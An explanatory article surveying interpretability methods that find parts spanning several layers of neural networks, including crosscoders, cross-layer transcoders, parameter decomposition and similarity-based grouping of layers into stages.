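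A feature that writes to many layers does not necessarily depend on many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder's encoder and measured the average relative change Sˡ in each feature's activation. They then calculated

functional coherence = Σₗ Sˡ / maxₗ Sˡ

which is 1 if a feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on eight. Standard crosscoders trained on eight layers averaged about 2. The same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder vectors gave more than 7, which made the features look much more spread out than they were.

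Demou and colleagues made two changes to the standard crosscoder. They built the vectors for all the layers from a shared set of components (factorisation), and they hid each layer from the encoder 5% of the time during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled functional coherence. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0. A language model classified 3,319 of the 16,384 features as having a shared meaning, up from 405 in the standard crosscoder.

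They also tested how well the features could classify texts, for example by topic or programming language. The scores are out of 100 and averaged over six tasks.

| Dictionary | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-layer autoencoders | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Factorised crosscoder | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
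| Factorised crosscoder with hidden layers | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

The factorised crosscoder did best without hiding any layers, even though factorisation alone did not increase functional coherence. The features therefore don't seem to have been useful for these tasks because they depended on more layers.

Standard crosscoders also had higher reconstruction error than the single-layer autoencoders, up to about twice as high. This seems to conflict with the results of Lindsey and colleagues, but they compared dictionaries with the same total number of features, whereas Demou and colleagues apparently gave each single-layer autoencoder as many features as the whole crosscoder.

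### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder describes what is present in each layer, but not how the network computes it. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input, so its features can replace the block's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of its features reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

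Let xˡ be the transformer's running total at layer l (the residual stream) and yˡ the output of that layer's MLP. Then

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wˡ_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ₌₁ˡ Wᵏ→ˡ_dec aᵏ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second formula adds up the contributions to layer l from the features of every layer k up to and including l. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Wˡ_dec,i‖ aˡᵢ)

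where ‖Wˡ_dec,i‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector, and λ and c are settings chosen before training. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active features. It also makes writing to several layers cheaper than in the crosscoder. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a total length of 4 in the crosscoder's penalty, but a length of only 2 when joined.

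Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When its features replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

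Cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer ones on all the team's measures. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with single-layer ones. In another, cross-layer features accounted for 61% of the influence flowing from the input to the output, compared with 37% for single-layer features. One reason is that single-layer transcoders often repeat the same feature. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

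The drawback of a cross-layer transcoder is that it needs many more decoder matrices. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so single-layer transcoders need 17 decoder matrices and a cross-layer transcoder needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153. The gain may also depend on the model, since *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that in an image model the cross-layer version only matches or slightly beats the single-layer one. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves the design by fixing the total number of active features and learning how to distribute them over the layers during training. It reports a lower error than the JumpReLU version while using 20% fewer active features.

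Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the approach on GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. The cross-layer transcoder also had features that promote later years, but some of them hardly depended on the starting year. For one output, the most influential feature could still promote 62 when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, so it may have missed others that depend more on the starting year.

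### Merging features into supernodes

Even a good dictionary of features leaves too many parts for a person to follow. Ameisen and colleagues explain a model's choice of next token with an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likely outputs and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge between two features shows how much one contributes to the other's input on a given prompt. Removing the least influential nodes makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces how much it explains by about 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes.

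The team therefore merges features with similar roles into supernodes. For instance, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the letter D mattered here, so the team treated them as one supernode. Other supernodes promoted "DA" or "DAG" as the output. Suppressing the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode weakened the "DA" supernode, as the graph predicted.

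A supernode can contain features from several layers and serves as one step in an explanation, so it fits the definition of a virtual layer well. But each supernode is specific to a particular prompt. On a prompt where capital letters matter, the three "digital" features might need to be in separate groups.

Ameisen and colleagues formed these groups by hand. They grouped features that respond to similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar connections, depending on the prompt. They tried clustering the features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge.

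Grouping features once for the whole model would save work, but the weights between features can be misleading. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs amount to about 331 million weights, which interfere with each other because they share far fewer real parameters. For example, the token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect hardly worsened the model's predictions. A clustering method that used only the size of the weights could therefore group features that never interact in practice.

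### Automating the grouping

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping for individual tasks. They worked with MLP neurons, citing evidence that neuron circuits are about as sparse as circuits of learned features, but the method also accepts features. For each neuron, they estimate which input tokens make it active and which outputs it promotes. If A is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and C the similarity of their effects on outputs, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity is

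S = 2AC / (A + C)

averaged over prompts. Two neurons with A = 0.9 and C = 0.1 score only 0.18, so they have to be alike in both ways. This deals with the mismatch that Lange and colleagues found between upstream and downstream groups.

Spectral clustering then forms the groups, although a person has to choose how many. On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs of neurons within groups had completely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14.4% for k-means. The groups were still not clearly separated, scoring only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group.

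*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups cross-layer features by fixed rules instead of clustering. The method runs each feature on four or five short prompts about related concepts and gives it one of four roles, such as detecting a word or promoting it as the next output. Features with the same role and concept form a supernode. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a human annotator had put 21 features into five.

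To test the groups, the team suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic Texas groups and 38 with the human-made ones, compared with six for the most influential features and none for random features. When the team tried all 2,450 swaps between states, 73% succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random features. Success varied by subject, from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters. The team counted the best result over several combinations and strengths, including for the random features. Because the random features came from outside the relevant concepts, the test shows that the method selects important features, but not that it divides them into supernodes correctly.

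Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that manual annotation takes one to two hours per graph. Their method uses a language model to describe each feature and then group the descriptions, which costs about five cents for a small graph. They compared these automatic groups with human groups on 15 graphs. Given a description of a supernode, a language model picked its member out of ten features 67% of the time for human groups and 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic groups, because the method formed them from the same kind of description. When the language model had to identify texts that activate a supernode's features, it scored 82% for both kinds of group.

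The method also found a supernode for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing this supernode made the right answer less likely. But the method ignores which layer a feature is in and what it connects to, and its groups for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known mechanism. The method seems good enough to produce a first draft for a person to check, which is how Patel and colleagues suggest using it.

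### Replacement errors and passive copies

Transcoder features are parts of a replacement for the network, and the replacement makes mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent those mistakes, so the graph could not show why the model refused. The graphs also treat attention as given, so they can show that "Sally" influenced the output, for example, but not why the model attended to that word.

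The usual remedy is to add the missing part back. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues corrected each layer by the exact amount of its error, which made the output match the original model's. Matching outputs don't guarantee the same mechanism, so they also changed features and compared the effects in the two models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains. Parameter decomposition avoids this kind of replacement by splitting the network's own weights.

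Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the network takes. Suppose feature A activates B in layer 2, and B activates C in layer 3. A transcoder can predict both layers by letting A write to them directly. Switching off B would then remove C from the network but not from the replacement model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical operations, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a possible case in their Copenhagen example, where single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other but the cross-layer graph did not. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they don't by themselves show that an explanation is better.

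Crosscoders have a different problem. A feature may appear in ten layers although only one computed it, because skip connections carry features forward. Lindsey and colleagues reply that the direction of many features drifts considerably from layer to layer, which simple copying would not cause. But they also found signs that MLPs pass many features on in a new direction without otherwise changing them. Drift therefore shows that later layers act on a feature, but not that they help compute it. The test by Demou and colleagues cannot show this either, because it hides layers from the crosscoder and leaves the network unchanged. A feature that the network carries unchanged through eight layers might score low because the encoder needs to read it from only one of them.

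Cross-layer transcoders are less vulnerable to this objection because they predict only what each MLP adds to the running total. A feature that skip connections merely carry along needs no decoder vectors for later layers. But a feature that writes to five MLP outputs could represent five blocks computing something in parallel, or one block computing it and four amplifying the result. Researchers could tell these apart by switching off the first block's contribution in the original network and checking whether the other four still make their contributions.

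## Splitting the weights into parts that span layers

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weights into parts, instead of training a substitute for some of its layers. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers, the parameter vector θ, and writes this list as a sum of lists of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a component. On any one input, removing all but a few components should leave the network's output unchanged. A single weight can be split among several components, whereas a learned weight mask keeps or removes each weight whole.

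The toy network has an exact decomposition into two components (the numbers are rounded):

| Link | Original weight | Component A | Component B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 to b1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a1 to b2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a2 to b1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| a2 to b2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b1 to c1 | 1 | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| b1 to c2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| b2 to c1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| b2 to c2 | 1 | −0.02 | 1.02 |

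If a2 is 0, component A alone gives c1 = 1.01 × a1 and c2 = 0.2 × a1, as the full network does. Component B then adds nothing, whether all, half or none of it remains, because its weights out of b1 and b2 cancel. So this division has no leakage, unlike the two columns of units. No partition of the units could achieve this, because b1 and b2 each take part in both components.

### Components that cover the whole network

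Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component has an entry for every weight in every layer, so it can span as many layers as it needs. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

- Faithfulness means that the components add up to the network's weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two.
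- Minimality means that few components reproduce the output on each input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters (its attribution), adds up only the k highest-scoring components, and compares the resulting output with the original.
- Simplicity means that each component uses as little machinery as possible. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from, and the loss approximates the total rank of all the matrices in the active components.

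Braun and colleagues tested whether APD could find parts that cross layers in a small network with two MLP blocks of 25 neurons each. The network computed 100 functions of the form y = x + ReLU(x), one for each input, and spread them over neurons in both blocks. APD found components that each computed one function using neurons from both blocks. The result was less clean than for a single-block network, because more components handled two functions at once.

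APD needs too much memory for realistic networks, since every component takes up as much as the whole network. Its results also depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. It still favours single layers to some extent, because rank is a property of one matrix, so a computation spread over two layers can count as more complicated than the same computation in one.

### Small pieces inside one matrix

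Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), cut the cost by learning much smaller parts. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activations with V_c and outputs U_c scaled by the result. Each component in the toy table consists of two pieces, one for the links into layer b and one for the links out of it. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

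SPD also replaces k with g, a learned estimate of each piece's causal importance that ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the input. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. The output should stay the same under this scaling, and a penalty keeps g as low as possible.

No piece can span two matrices, so any larger part requires a separate grouping step. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the pieces by eye, which was easy because they already knew how their toy networks worked. In the network with two blocks, each function had its own pieces in the blocks' input matrices. The 50 pieces from the output matrices were all important on every input, so they formed one large component across both blocks. SPD also handled a network with three blocks, which had been too hard for APD,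 although the results varied with the random starting values.

On a simpler network with one block, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, whereas SPD found a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because k was poorly chosen. If they are right, a single setting changed how APD divided a network with only 50 neurons.

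*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied the approach to a two-layer transformer that copies earlier text, and to GPT-2 small on just two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. With so few sentences, the decomposition may cover only a small part of the model. Training can then write new computation into the unused pieces, in which case the result no longer explains the original model.

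### The training objective, and why it includes an adversary

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a whole language model with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It keeps the rank-one pieces and the causal importances, and minimises

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_leftover

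L_leftover keeps the decomposition faithful to the weights. It is the mean squared size of the remainder after subtracting all the pieces from a weight matrix. VPD also treats this remainder as unimportant on every input, so training discourages it from containing anything the model needs.

L_importance sums gᵖ over all pieces and averages the result over positions in the text. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the important pieces.

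L_frequency discourages a piece from doing two unrelated jobs. If s is a piece's total importance over a batch of text (the sum of gᵖ), the term is proportional to the sum of s × log₂(1 + s) over all pieces. A piece with s = 8 contributes 25.4 to this sum, but two pieces with s = 4 together contribute only 18.6. Splitting a piece therefore reduces the term if its two halves are important on different inputs.

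L_stochastic, the test from SPD, scales pieces by random numbers between g and 1 and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. VPD applies this test to a random selection of matrices at each step.

L_adversarial makes the same comparison, but an optimiser chooses the numbers within the same limits so as to do the most damage.

Testing many combinations of removed components prevents a lookup table from passing as a good decomposition. Such a table could have one component for each training text that reproduces the right output on that text, plus one more that makes the components sum to the original weights. It would pass a test that always removed all the unimportant components together, but would fail if some of them stayed in and interfered. Requiring a decomposition to work under many combinations also makes it possible to combine explanations,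 because the components needed for two inputs should still work on both when put together.

Random combinations are not enough, because errors can cancel. Suppose 200 supposedly unimportant pieces each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Scaling them at random typically changes the output by about 0.04. An adversary that removes only the 100 downward pieces changes it by 1.

An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, idle circuits add small errors that normally cancel, but an unlimited adversary could make them add up instead. VPD therefore makes the adversary carry its choices over from one batch to the next, with three updates per batch, so that it finds faults that affect many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how resistant to the adversary a good decomposition needs to be.

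### Grouping the pieces across matrices

The three methods treat layers differently:

| Method | What training learns | How a part can span layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APD | Components with an entry for every weight | Directly, at some cost in the simplicity penalty |
| SPD | Rank-one pieces, each in one matrix | Researchers group pieces by eye |
| VPD | Rank-one pieces, each in one matrix | An algorithm groups pieces after training |

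VPD's grouping algorithm looks for the shortest description of which parts the model uses. It counts a piece as important at a position in the text if g is above 0.01, and a group as important if any of its pieces is. For k groups, the cost is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important and rᵢ is the number of pieces in it. The log₂ k term is the number of bits needed to name one group out of k. The other term is the cost of having to examine everything inside the group, and α sets its weight.

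Merging two pieces avoids having to name both, which helps when they are usually important together. When they rarely are, the reader has to examine pieces that the model isn't using. With 10,000 groups and α = 6.6, merging two pieces that are important equally often is worthwhile if each is important in more than half of the cases where the other is.

The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing the pair at random but strongly favouring merges that leave the objective lowest. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the grouping it had when merging stopped lowering the objective.

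This grouping ignores which matrix a piece comes from, so it can produce virtual layers. It also uses importance to the output, which is a better guide to function than activity alone. But it compares pieces only at the same position in the text, so it can miss pieces that work together on different words when attention moves information between them. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because the individual pieces were already fairly easy to interpret.

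### Decomposing a small language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 were important at each position.

This table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the share of the original model's training computation that had been used when it reached the same loss.

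| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important pieces alone therefore make a working but clearly worse model. The adversary can do much more damage, producing a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps to choose its numbers and 40 with 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces evidently matter a great deal.

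Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs with the pieces from VPD or with the features of per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activity. That advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders to match the model's final predictions, as VPD does. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 with 16 active features per layer, less than VPD did. But some of them had learned from the original model's activity, and the loss rose by about 3 when their inputs already contained errors from earlier replacements. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test.

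To compare interpretability, the team asked a language model to pick out the one text that didn't activate a given part or feature from several that did. VPD's parts did about as well as features from the usual transcoders, and better than features from transcoders trained on final predictions. This was true only after the team ignored values of g below 0.1, which seems reasonable because dropping parts with such low values hardly changed the loss.

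Most attention pieces span several heads. One piece of the layer 1 query matrix, which determines what each position looks for, was important on 97% of tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Studying the heads one at a time would have split this behaviour up.

### Two circuits

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with 59% probability. Bushnaq and colleagues again used an adversary to search for the pieces needed for this prediction, and kept 150. One of the two routes that stood out carries the information that a princess is female from the layer 0 MLP through the layer 3 attention. The other detects the verb "lost" and, through the layer 2 MLP, makes a pronoun more likely.

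A search without the adversary kept only six pieces, almost exactly those on the two main routes. With only these pieces, the model gave "her" a probability of 90%, higher than the full model did. But when the adversary could partly restore the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer on their own, but they do not suppress the routes that lead to other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects many circuits found with learned masks. The six pieces also work for "The lady lost", so they are not spurious, but a small circuit can leave out much of the computation.

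The other circuit closes an angle bracket. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with 55% probability. The search kept 158 pieces for this circuit. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the open bracket to the last position. This helps trigger a layer 2 search for an opening bracket, so the two layers work partly in sequence. Removing the circuit's attention output pieces in layer 1 lowered the probability of ">" to 1.5%, and removing those in layer 2 lowered it to 2%.

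This circuit includes a group that crosses layers. It has one piece in layer 1's value matrix, which determines what information attention carries, and two in layer 2's. All three are important mainly on left angle brackets. The group is a small virtual layer in the sense used here, although Bushnaq and colleagues did not test it by removing the whole group.

Because the pieces are parts of the real weights, researchers can also edit them. The team changed one piece's output so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, even though the team had picked a task that suited their method.

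### Cost, settings and uniqueness

VPD takes a lot of computation even for this small model. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the model itself. But the network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model, based on its reported dimensions. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough estimate that training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model.

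*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a method called ASPD to split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, ASPD recovers pieces inside attention heads that earlier research had identified, and connections between pieces in different layers. In one head, removing a query piece that responds to names and a key piece that responds to the words after them suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. ASPD trains the pieces of all the matrices together, but each piece belongs to a single matrix, so a part that spans layers is a set of connected pieces.

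Applying VPD to a new model usually requires retuning the penalty on importance and the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary. Too high a penalty ruins the reconstruction, while too low a penalty leaves too many pieces active. The number of available pieces matters much less. Runs with between half and four times the standard number all ended up using 6,500 to 7,000 pieces (counted slightly differently from the figure above). In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

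The pieces can differ between runs even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions the pieces write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole pieces, which have to match in both directions at once, it was 0.28. Features from the usual per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, and those from cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. Transcoders trained on final predictions did no better than VPD, at 0.44 and 0.35, so the inconsistency may come from training on the output rather than from splitting the weights.

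This weakens one result suggesting that VPD does not split parts unnecessarily. Only 2.7% of the pieces from the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest run, compared with 57% for per-layer transcoders. But a piece with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's pieces often have none.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of parts. Grouping the pieces does not remove this ambiguity. The similarity between grouped components was only 0.32, so a group such as the one for angle brackets might have different members in another run, or not appear at all.

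## Joining neighbouring layers into stages

The coarsest way to make virtual layers is to keep every layer whole and merge runs of neighbours that seem to do similar work. Twelve layers have 11 gaps between them, and each gap either is or isn't a boundary, so there are only 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible divisions. ULCMOD, by contrast, has to place about 530,000 neurons one by one. In a transformer, stages also keep the main advantage of layers, because a list of them can't miss a route through the network. (A transformer "layer" here means an attention part together with its MLP, as in most of this research.)

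### Measuring how alike two layers are

The simplest measure is cosine similarity. If x and y are the activations of two layers on the same input, their cosine similarity is x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. This makes sense only if the axes mean the same thing in both layers. The axes roughly do in a transformer, where all layers add to the same running total, but not in a convolutional network, where layers often differ even in their number of channels.

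Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided this problem by comparing how each layer arranges a set of inputs. Two layers are similar if both place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Put one layer's activations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and the other layer's in a table Y. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

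CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is also a cosine, but between two tables that list how similar each pair of inputs is in each layer. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because a measure that ignored every reversible linear map could not distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as test inputs.

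Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead:

GW = min over π of Σ (D₁(i, k) − D₂(j, l))² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ

Here D₁(i, k) is the distance between inputs i and k in one layer, and D₂(j, l) is the distance between inputs j and l in the other. The matching π pairs the points of the two layers, and the minimum is over all matchings. The result is 0 if the two sets of points have the same shape.

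Unlike CKA, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance can match an input in one layer to a different input in another. Suppose one layer places a cat and a dog at distance 1 and a car at distance 3 from both, while another layer places the cat and the car at distance 1 and the dog at distance 3 from both. The two triangles have the same side lengths, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0, but CKA is only 0.38. Gao and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it allows for more complicated transformations. It also means that two layers can count as similar even if they group the inputs differently. The best matchings the team plotted for five pairs of layers in a language model did pair different inputs.

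### Reading stages from a similarity matrix

Measuring every pair of layers gives a square matrix, in which a stage appears as a block of high values along the diagonal. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) gives the cosine similarities for a network with nine layers, L0 to L8. This table shows how similar three of them are to every layer:

| Layer | Similarity to L0 | Similarity to L2 | Similarity to L4 |
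| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| L1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| L2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| L3 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| L4 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| L5 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| L6 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| L7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| L8 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The paper divides the network into two stages, with the sharpest break between L5 and L6. But it includes L6 in the later stage in one place and leaves it out in another. L4 and L6, on opposite sides of the break, are also more similar (0.72) than L0 and L5, which are both in the first stage (0.66). Similarity in this network falls gradually with the distance between layers, so the exact boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

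An algorithm can at least make the choice of boundaries consistent. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) applies one to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For a chosen number of stages, the algorithm finds the boundaries that maximise the sum of the stages' average internal similarities. It first solves the problem for short runs of layers and then extends those solutions. With three stages, it divides the 12-layer DINOv2 into layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12. The algorithm always returns the requested number of stages, even if the similarity matrix has no clear blocks.

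Gao and colleagues tested their distance on a small transformer whose stages they knew because they had trained its three layers one at a time. The first layer computed c₁ = (a + b) mod 59, the second c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31 and the third c = (c₂ + b) mod 17. The closest matches for c₁ and c₂ were the outputs of the first and second layers, as expected. For c, nine places in the network tied for the closest match, including the output of the second layer.

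The team then compared 93 places in the network with each other, without using the correct values, and saw three groups. The team links these groups to the three functions, but that link seems wrong. Each layer has 31 consecutive places. One group covers roughly places 20 to 44 and 52 to 72, so it includes parts of all three layers. Another covers places 12 to 19 and 45 to 51, which are at similar positions within the first and second layers. The groups may therefore reflect kinds of operation that every layer contains.

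The results were tidier for BERT, an older 12-layer language model, after fine-tuning to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. Spectral clustering put layers 1–8 in one group and layers 9–12 in the other, although it could have grouped layers that weren't neighbours. CKA showed similar blocks, as did models trained from other random starting points. On a second set of reviews, the first large change came at layers 10 and 11. ResNet9, a small image classifier, split into three or four parts.

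BERT had no clear stages before fine-tuning, so the boundary seems to mark where fine-tuning changed the model. Gao and colleagues say the earlier layers capture both syntax and meaning, which the method does not separate.

They also report that BERT's first four layers, with a classifier on top, reached an accuracy of 97.86%, compared with 97.87% for all 12. But this test discards half of the first stage along with the second, so it cannot confirm a boundary after layer 8. In a more relevant test, only the later layers were fine-tuned, and accuracy did not change sharply at that boundary. It was 97.47% with layers 8–12, 97.43% with 9–12, 97.19% with 10–12, 96.7% with 11–12 and 93.11% with layer 12 alone.

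Different similarity measures can also suggest different stages. In models for tabular data, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found pairs of layers with a high CKA, meaning that they arrange the inputs in similar ways, even though their individual activations point in quite different directions.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Besides measuring how similar layers' contents are, researchers can test what the layers do by deleting or reordering them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. However, deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

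Together with other measurements, some of which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, this led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages:

| Stage | Where | Proposed function | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to the previous few tokens; great sensitivity to deletion |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build up features of the text | Features become easier to read out, but there is little progress towards a prediction |
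| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn features into candidate next tokens | More neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and tokens that are no longer useful | More neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes one explanation for the robustness, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the running total is a rough guess that each layer improves a little, so later layers can make up for a missing one. But swapping two neighbouring layers would also do little harm if they had unrelated functions that didn't depend on each other. The experiments therefore show that the order of the middle layers matters little, but they don't show that these layers share a function.

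In newer models, too, the layers' behaviour changes around the middle. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama on ten mathematics problems. In the first half, the layers' contributions tend to oppose the running total, which suggests that they erase information. In the second half, the contributions mostly reinforce the total and are smaller relative to it. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changes what later layers compute and has almost no effect on later tokens, but it affects the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer does. The second half therefore seems to make many separate adjustments to the prediction, which fits the last two stages that Lad and colleagues proposed.

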